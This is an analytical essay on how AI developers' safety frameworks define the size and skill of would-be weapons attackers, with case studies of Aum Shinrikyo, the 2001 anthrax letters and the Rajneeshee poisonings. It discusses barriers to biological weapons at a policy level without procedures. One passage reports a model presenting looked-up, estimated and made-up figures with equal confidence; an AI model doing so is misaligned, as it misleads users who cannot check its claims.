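There are good reasons to describe attackers by their resources. Money can buy equipment, advice, labor and now the work of AI agents. One person who can pay for fifty agents may get more done than five people who can't afford any, so a head count alone could be misleading. A threshold based on resources also avoids an arbitrary line between, say, three people and four. And "actors" can include a team, which "a non-expert" did not clearly do.

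The new wording also makes some tests easier to design, because evaluators can turn "low to medium resourced" into a budget and see what people achieve with it. They still have to decide how many people share the budget, which could change the result.

The main difficulty with Google's phrase is that it leaves open whether labor counts as a resource. Ten volunteers who each work 20 hours a week for 50 weeks put in 10,000 hours together, while one person on the same schedule puts in 1,000. If skilled help costs $50 an hour, the lone person would need $450,000 to buy the other 9,000 hours. The volunteers have far more resources than the lone person if labor counts, but both have equally low resources if only money does.

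It is also unclear whether "low-resourced" describes each member or the whole group. A hundred people with $2,000 each have $200,000 together. If Google means the group's total resources, a group can stop being low-resourced just by recruiting more members.

The current version of Google's framework also doesn't specify how skilled the people are. Version 1.0 distinguished non-experts from experts and linked each to a different kind of threat. That distinction now matters only if Google builds it into its unpublished reference scenarios.

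The wording can also exclude people whom the first version covered. A multimillionaire with no scientific training counted as a non-expert in 2024 but would hardly count as a "low to medium resourced" actor now. This may seldom matter, because poorer amateurs can usually learn the same things from a model. It could matter if the project needed equipment that only the rich amateur could afford.

### Microsoft and the industry's common wording

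Microsoft's 2025 tiers for known weapons also describe attackers by skill, and Microsoft gives a higher rating to models that help less skilled people. OpenAI's scale runs the other way, from novices at High to an expert at Critical. The scales differ because Microsoft keeps the type of weapon the same, so helping less skilled people means more people could make it, while OpenAI reserves Critical for novel weapons, which it assumes only an expert could develop.

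Neither company changes the number of people between levels. The levels differ in the attacker's skill, but they don't specify whether a team of medium-skilled people counts as medium-skilled or more skilled. The wording common to Frontier Model Forum members includes teams because, like Anthropic's, it refers to "individuals or groups".

The table compares these phrases with Anthropic's. No developer states a smallest or largest actor, so the table lists the smallest and largest that a literal reading of each phrase allows.

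| Threshold | Phrase | Grammatical number | Smallest actor covered | Largest actor covered | Headcount stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "individuals or groups" | Plural | One person | A group of any size | No |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "a well-resourced team" | Singular noun for several people | Two people | A state program | No |
| OpenAI, known weapons (High) | "novice" actors, defined as "anyone" with a basic background | Plural, then singular | One person | Any number of novices | No |
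| OpenAI, novel weapons (Critical) | "an expert" | Singular | One person | One person, or an expert with a staff | One, if read literally |
| OpenAI, autonomous weapons work and cyberattacks (Critical) | "without human intervention" | None | Nobody taking part in the work | Anyone who can start the model | Zero during the work |
| OpenAI, cyber operations (High) | No attacker mentioned | None | One person | A state | No |
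| OpenAI, cyber operations (Tier 2) | "small organizations" | Plural | A few people with a lasting structure | Unclear, but smaller than a state agency | No |
| Google, weapons | "low to medium resourced actors" | Plural | One person | An organization with a modest budget | No |
| Google, cyberattacks | No attacker mentioned | None | One person | A state | No |
| Microsoft, known weapons (2025) | Attackers of high, medium or low skill | Singular | One person | Unclear | No |

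In the table, only OpenAI's singular "expert" and its phrase "without human intervention" suggest an exact number of people. Even these numbers are uncertain, because the expert may have assistants and somebody has to start the autonomous model.

Developers state the number of people more precisely when those people are their own employees. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving "every OpenAI researcher" a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That means one extra worker per researcher, and OpenAI knows how many researchers it has. Google's threshold for automated research requires a model that can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. If "any" means every such team, the model must match even the largest team or the one that is hardest to match. Anthropic's test goes further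 and covers its whole research staff.

Developers know less about attackers than about their own staff, but they can state an assumed number of people without knowing how many a real attacker would have. Anthropic has done this for money, giving the example of a team with millions of dollars, and a developer could just as easily specify a team of five.

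## What "individuals or groups" can mean

A model must be able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to cross the known-weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The phrase leaves open whether helping groups is enough, or whether the model must help a person working alone, or must do both. Two developers could therefore agree on all of a model's test results but disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

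### Three readings

Let S(n) mean that the model significantly helps an actor made up of n people with basic technical backgrounds, so that S(1) is about a lone person and S(5) is about a group of five. Help is significant if it raises the actor's chance of success by at least an amount the developer has chosen.

The phrase allows at least three readings:

- On the any-size reading, a model crosses the threshold if S(n) holds for at least one value of n.
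- On the lone-person reading, it crosses only if S(1) holds.
- On the every-small-size reading, it crosses only if S(n) holds for every n from 1 up to some limit, such as 5.

A model that helps actors of every small size also helps a lone person, and a model that helps a lone person helps actors of at least one size. The any-size reading therefore triggers safeguards first, the lone-person reading second and the every-small-size reading last, although two or all three may trigger them at the same time. The table counts actors of up to five people as small.

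| What the model contributes | Sizes it helps | Any size | Lone person | Every small size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge, but too much work remains for one or two people | 3, 4, 5 | Crosses | Does not cross | Does not cross |
| A skill that groups of four or five usually have already | 1, 2, 3 | Crosses | Crosses | Does not cross |
| Missing knowledge and most of the work | 1 to 5 | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |

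Under the every-small-size reading, if groups of five can already do a task without a model, S(5) is false and no model can cross the threshold for that task. This is odd because it holds however much a model helps people working alone.

The any-size reading seems the most natural, because a capability threshold is a trigger, and when a rule says what triggers a duty, "or" usually means that either thing is enough. A café that has to post a warning if it serves nuts or shellfish, for example, must post one even if it serves only nuts. The any-size reading also fits the purpose of the threshold, because a catastrophe caused by four people is no smaller than one caused by a single person. Ordinary English doesn't settle the matter, though. A boat licensed to carry "individuals or groups" can carry both, which favors the every-small-size reading.

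Anthropic's other descriptions of the threat don't show which reading is correct. Its February 2026 Risk Report refers to "individuals or small groups with limited resources" on one page and "individuals or groups with relatively modest resources" on the next. A page by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of its models, mentions only "people with basic STEM backgrounds". Both phrases in the Risk Report add a limit on resources that isn't in the threshold, and the first also adds a limit on size.

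### Why success and uplift behave differently

If the question is whether an actor can succeed, testing one size of actor roughly settles it for the others. A group can usually do what one of its members can, because the others can stand aside and let that member work. The chance of success therefore generally rises with the number of people, although a larger group also has more people who might talk or make a mistake.

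Uplift is the difference between an actor's chance of success with the model and its chance without it. For an actor of n people, these chances are M(n) and B(n), respectively. S(n) holds when M(n) − B(n) is large enough. Both chances tend to rise with n, so their difference can rise or fall as n grows.

Intelligence targeting, which means finding people or organizations and tracking them closely enough to act against them, illustrates how uplift can fall as a group grows. Anthropic describes this work as labor-intensive and suggests that cheap AI labor could let individuals and small groups do it when they could not before. In a hypothetical case, a lone person has a 1% chance of success without a model and 40% with one, while five people who can divide the searching might go from 35% to 42%. If "significant" means at least ten percentage points, S(1) is true and S(5) is false, even though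 the group does better than the lone person both with and without the model.

Conversely, a model can enable a small team to succeed but not an individual. Suppose that a project needs 6,000 hours of work within a year and some knowledge that no novice has. A model supplies the knowledge but does none of the work. One person working full time can put in about 2,000 hours and fails with or without the model. Five people have 10,000 hours between them, so they lack only the knowledge and can succeed with the model. S(5) is therefore true and S(1) is false.

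Tests on lone people can still help set a lower bound on the uplift for groups. If a group of five does at least as well with the model as a lone person does, then M(5) is at least M(1), and the uplift for the group is at least M(1) − B(5). For example, if lone people succeed 25% of the time with the model and groups of five succeed 3% of the time without it, the groups gain at least 22 percentage points. But an evaluator who has tested only lone people would need to measure the groups' 3% baseline separately.

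Failure generalizes from groups to individuals more easily than success does. If groups of five with the model almost never succeed at a task, individuals with the model won't either, so the model cannot be giving them much uplift on that task. An evaluator who wants to rule out uplift for every group size up to five could therefore start by testing groups of five.

### Whose background, and how large a group?

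The words "with basic technical backgrounds" could describe every member of a group or the group as a whole. Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of such a background.

Suppose a group consists of one chemistry graduate and four friends who left school at sixteen. The group has a basic technical background because the graduate has one, but the other four members do not. If every member must have that background, the group is too unskilled to fall within the threshold, which Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended. It makes more sense to treat "basic" as an upper limit, so that people with less training also count.

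Even with a ceiling, someone has to decide whether to measure a group's skill by its most skilled member or by the members' combined knowledge. Five graduates in five different subjects each have a basic background, but their combined knowledge is broader than any single degree provides. The group would fall under the ceiling by the first measure but might exceed it by the second.

The phrase also sets no limit on group size. If it had one, raising the limit from five people to twenty would make the any-size reading easier to satisfy, because there would be fifteen more sizes at which the model might help. It would make the every-small-size reading harder to satisfy, because the model would have to help at all twenty sizes. The lone-person reading would stay the same.

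The skill ceiling may limit group size indirectly. A group of 200 people is likely to include somebody with advanced training, or to be able to recruit one. If one such person puts a group over the ceiling, few very large groups will qualify, though a large sect whose members all have modest educations would still be covered.

### What share of novices must a model help?

OpenAI's threshold for known weapons concerns help that "enables" novices to create them, but it doesn't specify what share of novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 revision, points out that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them.

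The expected number of capable attackers varies widely with the share of novices a model enables. This example assumes that ten million people have the relevant background and that 200 of them, who are no more or less able than the rest, would attempt an attack. A model that enables 0.01% of novices would then produce 0.02 capable attackers on average. One that enables 10% would produce 20, and one that enables everyone would produce 200. People who want to carry out an attack may work harder than the average novice, so the share of them a model enables could be higher.

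The share also depends on whether novices work alone. If a model enables one novice in five, and a group needs only one such person, a random group of five has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of including at least one. A rule that applies only to models that enable "most novices" would therefore cover this model if evaluators counted groups of five, but not if they counted individuals.

Anthropic's wording has the same gap, and one of its trials shows why an average score cannot fill it. In the trial, reported in the February Risk Report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The ratio was about 2.5, slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the level for stronger safeguards. Although the model raised the average score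 substantially, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi also strongly criticizes OpenAI's revision, but thinks the biological and chemical definitions make more sense than before. That approval is compatible with the complaint about shares, because a threshold can describe the right people without specifying how many of them the model must help.

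The acceptable share of people or teams who succeed depends on how much harm one success would do. OpenAI lists the rate of jailbreaks in past deployments as possible evidence that its safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this rate is weak evidence about whether one sophisticated team could keep breaking a new model's protections. It might be enough if the concern were a hundred teams and a few successes were tolerable. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, even a 0.01% success rate among novices may be too high.

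### Hard cases

**Five undergraduates from different fields** are not experts, so they fall within the threshold unless the evaluator treats their combined knowledge as more than basic. A model that significantly helps them crosses the threshold under the any-size reading, but their results don't count under the lone-person reading. They can already teach each other their own subjects, so a model that did only that would add little. Help with practical laboratory work could add more, because none of them has experience with it.

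Contractors who don't know the purpose of their work are not collaborators, so someone acting alone who hires them still counts as an individual, even with the labor of six people. People could hire contractors before the model existed, so the baseline has to include them. The uplift is only what the model adds, perhaps by helping an untrained person manage specialists. A test that forbids participants to hire anyone could underestimate what the person could do without the model, and might also miss one of the main ways in which the model helps.

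**A group of novices with one expert** falls outside the threshold if every member must have no more than a basic background, and probably also if the most skilled member sets the group's level. Yet it may gain more from a model than a group made up only of novices. In chemistry tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model provided more capability to users with more expertise. Experts can also protect a group from the model's mistakes. When Anthropic tested the later Claude Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A model could therefore help the mixed group considerably before it helped novices enough to cross the threshold. Expertise counts only if it is in a relevant field, so a professor of medieval history is a novice for this purpose.

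If two hundred strangers post partial answers to a technical problem online, and one reader combines them for a harmful purpose the others don't share, the actor is the reader alone. The posts belong in the baseline if the strangers wrote them without the model. If they got the answers from the model, the reader benefits from it indirectly, and including the posts in the baseline would understate the uplift. A forum whose members all know and support the aim is closer to a group, possibly a very large one.

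**One person running fifty AI agents** is still one person, since n counts humans, and every reading covers this case. Counting the agents as members would give the actor 51 members and make the model's work look like that of a large group. The agents' contribution belongs in the uplift. To measure S(1) fairly, an evaluator would have to let participants run as many agents as a real attacker could afford, because one person with a single chat window may achieve much less. Running fifty agents well is also a skill. In one weapons trial, Anthropic formed three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The threshold doesn't specify whether someone can be an expert in using AI and still have only a "basic technical background".

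### The case for and against a loose phrase

These cases are also the best argument for leaving the phrase loose. No drafter could have listed them all, and "individuals or groups" covers most of them. A more exact phrase could also create a loophole. If the threshold specified "a team of up to five", a developer with evidence only about teams of six could release the model without extra protection, even though a sixth member doesn't make a team harmless.

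But the loose phrase closes this loophole only on the any-size reading. The wording does not clearly prevent a developer from looking at its results, adopting the lone-person reading, and disregarding everything it had learned about groups.

The phrase also leaves room for judgment, which Anthropic thinks it needs. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required. This is a good reason to keep testing methods flexible, but a weaker reason to leave the actor undefined, because a developer could specify groups of up to ten people and still change its tests every month.

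Critics, on the other hand, can argue that no test could clearly show that a model falls short of the threshold, because without a limit on group size there is always a larger group that might succeed. If lone participants fail, a group of three might succeed, and if three fail, ten might. If the limit were ten people, repeated failure by well-equipped groups of ten would also be evidence that the model doesn't give smaller groups enough help to succeed, at least on the tasks tested.

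In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the known-weapons threshold. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the threshold anyway, as it had with earlier models.

The number of people is probably a small part of this uncertainty. In February, Anthropic gave three reasons for doubting how far its test results apply to real attacks: it was unsure about the characteristics and skill of threat actors, experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on knowledge, and the tests had to use substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Stating a group size would partly reduce the first doubt, but not the other two.

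The vagueness has not weakened the safeguards in this case either, because Anthropic chose caution when in doubt. Anthropic explains in its system card that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary protections are already in place. That is sensible if the answer would not change what the company does. But a developer that has not yet paid for those protections could use the same doubt as a reason to wait. Anthropic acknowledges that organizations may have very different views of good risk assessment.

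## What a team has that a lone person lacks

Group size matters to a capability threshold because working with other people brings benefits and problems that working alone does not. A model that does a colleague's work might supply some of the benefits without the problems, so its effect depends on both.

### What extra people bring

A team has more working hours than one person, but the gain depends on whether its members can divide the work. Four people can read four sets of documents at once, but they cannot shorten a process that has to run for three weeks. In a long process, a second person is mostly useful for covering when the first is asleep, ill or at a day job.

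Team members also bring different specialties. If a project needs four skills, each of which one graduate in ten has independently of the others, a random graduate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having all four. A random group of five has a 41% chance of including someone with any particular skill, and so about a 2.8% chance (0.41⁴) of covering all four, roughly 280 times the chance for one person. A group that recruits deliberately can do better. But people often form groups with friends, fellow students or members of the same congregation, who tend to know similar things, so the fifth member adds less than in this calculation.

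Colleagues also catch each other's errors. If two people each independently overlook a fifth of the mistakes in a plan, only 4% get past both of them. But people with the same training tend to miss the same mistakes, and a colleague who is afraid to report bad news is no help.

Finally, a group is more likely to have access to money and facilities. One member may have savings, another a building, and a third a job in a laboratory. A lone person seldom has all three.

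### Hands-on knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't fully put into words, such as a baker's sense of when the dough is ready. People usually learn it by practicing alongside someone who already has it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and considers the need for tacit knowledge one of the main obstacles to making biological weapons.

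Some of this knowledge belongs to teams. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes one scientist's personal skill from the "communal knowledge" of people who have worked together on a project. No member has all of this communal knowledge, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organization's habits and ways of dividing work also hold knowledge that perhaps nobody has written down.

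Her main example is a Soviet weapon that scientists designed at one institute and sent to another site for production. The second site had trained staff, state backing, detailed instructions and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team from the first institute came to work beside them. Adapting the instructions to the new site then took three more years of testing.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could make a bioweapon. At first he thought it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he kept naming more kinds of expertise, and he concluded that one person could not have them all. Former American weapons scientists also became less confident when she asked them to do the same.

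The interviews are evidence only of experts' opinions, and those experts knew only how a state would build the weapons. A state program may aim for more weapons, or more reliable ones, than a terrorist would settle for. But the interviews suggest that people underestimate the difficulty when they think about the project as a whole and don't count the specialists.

If communal knowledge is as important as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes, it also affects Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, where the model substitutes for a missing specialist. A specialist who has left a successful team may bring only part of what the team knew, so a model that matched the specialist might not be enough.

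### What extra people cost

Coordination takes time, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. Three people form three pairs, while twelve form 66. A leader can simplify coordination by having every member report to one person, but then members can't easily ask each other for help.

Secrecy makes teamwork harder. A member who isn't told the purpose of the work can't betray it, but also can't notice when the work fails to serve it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee success, and that working in secret restricts the spread of knowledge within a program. A lone person doesn't have to keep secrets from colleagues, but has no colleagues to learn from.

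Mistrust affects what people tell their leaders. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book on the subject, mention research on the failed nuclear programs of Iraq and Libya, where scientists and officials feared their dictators and gave them unrealistic estimates of progress. People working alone can also overestimate their progress, but not because they want to please a superior.

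Every member also raises the risk of exposure. A member may confess, boast, quit, or attract the police over something unrelated. Loyalty reduces this risk, so five siblings may be less likely to be exposed than two strangers.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect that tried and failed to make effective biological weapons in the early 1990s, then killed people with a chemical weapon. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It controlled about two dozen properties, had offices in three other countries, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons programs. The sect was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, although most were young and inexperienced.

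Only about a dozen members of Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle personally carried out the attacks and other serious crimes. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws partly on interviews with former leaders in prison, reports that the leaders kept the weapons work to themselves. This protected the secret but cut them off from the skills and second opinions of thousands of followers.

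The leaders made this worse by doing much of the daily work themselves, including driving the trucks, and by exaggerating their progress to please the sect's founder, Shoko Asahara. These details come from *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary of the first edition of the Danzig report. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published both. In addition, the chief biologist had trained as a virologist, but the project involved bacteria.

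Even light police pressure had a large effect on Aum. In 1990 the police arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing about the weapons. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its facilities. A lone person is much less likely to have an associate whose property deals attract police attention.

Aum limited defection, partly through violence. When one member became disillusioned and tried to leave in 1989, the sect killed him. Bleek suggests that members of the inner circle also found it hard to leave because they had already committed crimes together.

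Far fewer people could therefore contribute ideas to Aum's weapons program than belonged to the sect. Its size brought it money, buildings and labor, but not the right biologist or honest reports.

Aum's case alone cannot show whether a better-run sect would have succeeded. Bleek thinks Aum's failure had several causes, any one of which might have been enough, and that its own bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of the task. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the sect's engineering problems to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and erratic leadership, problems that not every large group has.

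The chemical attacks also make it harder to blame the biological program's failure entirely on poor organization. Asahara led both programs, and the same inner circle worked in the same secrecy, yet the two main chemical attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Danzig thinks the biological program did worse because it depended more on hands-on skill. On that view, poor organization hurt the group most where it also lacked tacit knowledge.

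### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI closed its investigation in 2010 and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, had acted alone.

Bleek counts Aum's program and these letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. If the FBI is right, one man killed five people with the letters, while Aum, with thousands of members, failed to kill anyone with a biological weapon, so head count is a poor guide to what an actor can do.

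But Ivins had worked at the Army laboratory for about two decades by then. His employer had given him training, equipment, materials and experienced colleagues, none of whom had to know about the plan. He had the secrecy of a lone person, since nobody else could give him away, but his skill and access were closer to those of someone in a state program.

So the Ivins case shows that one expert inside an institution can manage without collaborators. It doesn't show what an outsider with a basic technical background could do, and the known-weapons thresholds mainly concern such outsiders. A model's advice would also have added little to what Ivins already knew.

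The attribution to Ivins is uncertain. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If someone helped him, or if the FBI had the wrong man, we can learn much less from the case about working alone.

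### The Rajneeshee poisonings

The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, built a commune of several thousand people in rural Oregon. In 1984 some of them contaminated food at restaurants in a nearby town to test a plan for keeping voters at home during a county election. At least 751 people fell ill, and nobody died.

About a dozen members took part in the plot. Their leader was Ma Anand Sheela, the guru's secretary, who largely ran the commune. A nurse who managed its medical services provided most of the expertise, and the others mainly provided labor and loyalty.

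The commune gave this small group money, a clinic with a laboratory, and a leader people were used to obeying. But the plotters had to keep their secret from thousands of neighbors, and did so for about a year. Health officials at first blamed the restaurants' food handlers. The plot came to light after Sheela and several allies left the commune in September 1985 and Rajneesh publicly accused them of crimes. Investigators then searched the commune, and former members testified.

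A falling-out therefore exposed the group, but only after the attack. The delay matters for any estimate of how much safer a lone attacker is, because a group can do its damage before it falls apart.

The attack may not have needed twelve people, since the nurse might have been able to make customers at one or two restaurants ill by herself. The weapon was also much less demanding than those in the thresholds, so the group's success is weak evidence of whether twelve similar people could cause a catastrophe.

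The Aum and Rajneeshee attacks were each the work of about a dozen people, though both groups look like organizations from the outside. An evaluator would be right to classify them as organizations by their resources, but they were closer to small teams in error-checking and the risk of betrayal.

### Datasets on lone actors and cells

Three famous cases can't give a success rate, so researchers have also tried to count attempts. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) plots and attacks by non-state actors. *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) uses it and a second dataset on radiological and nuclear cases to compare formal terrorist organizations with lone actors and "autonomous cells", small groups without ties to a larger body.

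The lone actors and cells made cruder, smaller and less frequent attempts than the organizations. They also seemed to match their ambitions to their abilities, whereas Aum overreached by designing a chemical plant that could have supplied an army.

START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* describes a talk by Pinson on 458 events from 1990 to 2011. Lone actors and cells made up 14% of the perpetrators. About 51% of their events led to an actual attack, compared with 42% for formal organizations.

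| | Lone actors and autonomous cells | Formal organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of perpetrators | 14% | Not given |
| Events that led to an attack | 51% | 42% |
| Events that did not | 49% | 58% |

This is only weak evidence that plots involving more people are more likely to fail before the attack, because the nine-point gap could easily be chance. If lone actors and cells, who make up 14% of the perpetrators, also account for about 14% of the events, that is only about 64 events, and the margin of error on their 51% is about 12 percentage points either way.

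Not all the events without an attack were foiled plots. Breiger (2016) describes a later version of the database, with 534 cases, whose categories range from very early plans through attempts to acquire materials to actual use. Some plotters presumably gave up or couldn't make the weapon work. Someone who chooses a simple weapon is also more likely to end up using it, and Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors tend to choose simple ones. Lone actors' higher rate of attacks may therefore reflect modest aims more than secrecy.

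The gap could also come from how cases enter the database. Attacks tend to become public, but an abandoned plot usually becomes public only if somebody talks, and a lone plotter may have told nobody. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 lone plots and 100 group plots, and 20 of each end in an attack. If researchers record every attack but learn of only 20 of the 80 abandoned lone plots and 40 of the 80 abandoned group plots, their data will show an attack rate of 50% for lone plotters and 33% for groups, even though the true rate is 20% for both.

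Other limits affect what the figures can say about AI thresholds:

- START counts lone actors and autonomous cells together, so its percentages can't distinguish one person from a group of four.
- The database covers only people with ideological motives, as Breiger notes. A scientist with a private grievance falls outside it, although START's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) describes a new prototype for criminal cases.
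- Chemical weapons account for about 76% of all CBRN terrorism, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). The totals therefore say more about chemical plots than about biological ones.

Research on terrorism in general, reviewed by the American research organization CNA (2025), also finds that lone actors are harder to catch than members of groups because they leave fewer traces. CNA reports that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security considered lone actors the most lethal domestic extremist threat in 2022. But one reason the agencies gave was that lone actors can get weapons easily, which isn't true of the weapons in the thresholds. Someone who spends a year buying equipment and practicing in a rented building also leaves more traces, even without accomplices, than a shooter who may need only a few days to prepare.

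These sources don't show how the chance of being foiled changes as a plot grows from one person to two, five or twelve. If some participants at the Hague workshop were right about closed cells, the risk of exposure might stay low for very small teams and rise sharply only once the teams have to recruit beyond people they trust.

### Does organization matter as much as knowledge?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that organization matters rests largely on state programs. According to Eden and colleagues' account of her book, the American program suffered from divided management, poor coordination and repeated reorganizations, and never produced much. In the Soviet program, rigid planning and secrecy led staff to focus on following procedures and sometimes to fake results. Both programs had many excellent scientists, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain their problems.

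Yet the Soviet Union produced weapons agents by the ton. A badly run program can succeed despite enormous waste if it has enough people, money and time. A team of five can't waste that much and still succeed, so organization may matter even more to a small team than to a state, although a small team has less to organize.

One objection is that a determined individual can avoid these problems altogether, since someone working alone needs no meetings, receives no false reports from subordinates, and can't suffer a split in the leadership. If the FBI's account of the 2001 anthrax letters is right, such a person can succeed. Aum also failed partly because of mistakes that a more careful person would not repeat.

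This is a good reply to the claim that biological weapons always need an organization. It is less persuasive about tacit knowledge, because Ivins acquired his inside an organization. A clearer counterexample would be someone who had never worked in a relevant laboratory, learned the necessary skills alone and then made a comparable weapon, but none of the three cases comes close to that.

Eden and colleagues ask whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument will still hold with new gene-editing tools, and the same question applies more broadly to AI. She is skeptical that technology will overturn it. She points out that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new tool would let untrained individuals make biological weapons, but old barriers have remained. She regards a model's instructions as another form of written knowledge, which a novice can neither check nor adapt to local conditions.

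Earlier predictions failed, which is some reason for doubt, but few people have attempted these weapons, so the predictions had few chances to come true. A model also differs from a manual in that it can answer questions and respond to a user's description of what went wrong. This may replace some of a colleague's help, particularly error-checking. It is less clear that a model can replace years of laboratory practice or the knowledge a team develops by working together.

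Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes studying what scientists can do with AI tools in practice, and judging each tool by its effect on the whole process of making a weapon. The second proposal is especially important for people working alone, because they have to complete every stage themselves.

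## How uplift changes with team size when AI replaces a collaborator

A simple calculation shows that a mediocre AI can add more to a team of three than to one person, even though a lone person has no colleagues to fill their gaps. Which of the two gains more can also depend on how uplift is measured.

### Four ways to replace a colleague

Substitution means that a model does work the actor would otherwise have needed another person to do. That person might have been an adviser, an extra worker, a specialist with skills the actor lacks, or a coordinator, and a model may be good at one of these jobs and poor at the rest.

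An adviser answers questions and points out mistakes, but the user still does the work. The benefit depends on whether the user can ask sensible questions and recognize bad answers. In chemistry tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model presented figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up. Users could tell the difference only by working out the figures again, and a novice who needs an adviser is unlikely to be able to do that.

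Extra labor is work the actor knows how to do but has no time for, such as reading two thousand documents. Errors do less damage here because the user can check a sample of the results. A skilled person working alone probably gains the most, since they lack time rather than knowledge. But a model with no robot or laboratory can't supply physical labor.

When AI fills in for a specialist the group lacks, it supplies a skill that nobody in the group has, so this is the kind of substitution users are least able to check. It is also the most worrying kind for novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas".

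A coordinator divides the work, keeps track of who needs what, and notices when two people's parts don't fit together. A lone person hardly needs one, except to manage contractors or many AI agents, but a dozen people who aren't allowed to talk freely to each other may need one badly. Evidence on how well current models coordinate is mixed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, expert testers thought the model very strong at logistics, but it also drew up unworkable plans that ignored stated limits on laboratory space and staff.

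A question-and-answer test mostly measures a model's value as an adviser. It can miss the model's value as labor or as a coordinator, which can lead evaluators to misjudge which size of group the model helps.

### Anthropic's test for a missing specialist

Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, is the clearest example of a threshold based on substitution, because the model has to "functionally substitute" for the specialist whom a well-resourced team lacks. "Functionally" means that the model doesn't need a specialist's knowledge or methods, as long as the team can finish the whole job with its help. A model that outscored every specialist in an exam would not meet the threshold if the team remained stuck.

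The wording doesn't specify how good the substitute must be. Suppose a team would succeed 10% of the time by itself, 40% with the specialist and 25% with the model. The model would then raise the success rate by half as much as the specialist would. The team "could" accomplish the task with the model, which suggests that the model crosses the threshold, but a model that helps half as much as the specialist is not obviously a substitute. Anthropic gives no success rate that would settle the question.

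In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short. Its expert testers rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it a 0. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any of its models a 4.

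The testers' complaints explain why. They said the model rarely produced new ideas and tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it. It built on whatever framing the user supplied, so it answered weak questions poorly. It occasionally misrepresented earlier findings in ways that only someone familiar with the field would notice, and it missed how errors compound over a program with many steps.

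Errors that only experts can catch are a particular problem when AI replaces a specialist, because a team that hires a specialist to fill a gap has no one else who can spot mistakes in that field. The AI hasn't replaced the specialist if the team still needs one to check its work.

Anthropic decided that neither model crossed the threshold, but the judgment was not clear-cut. In one exercise, graders could not reliably tell the plans of generalist biologists from those of specialists when both groups had the model. Anthropic still applied the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5.

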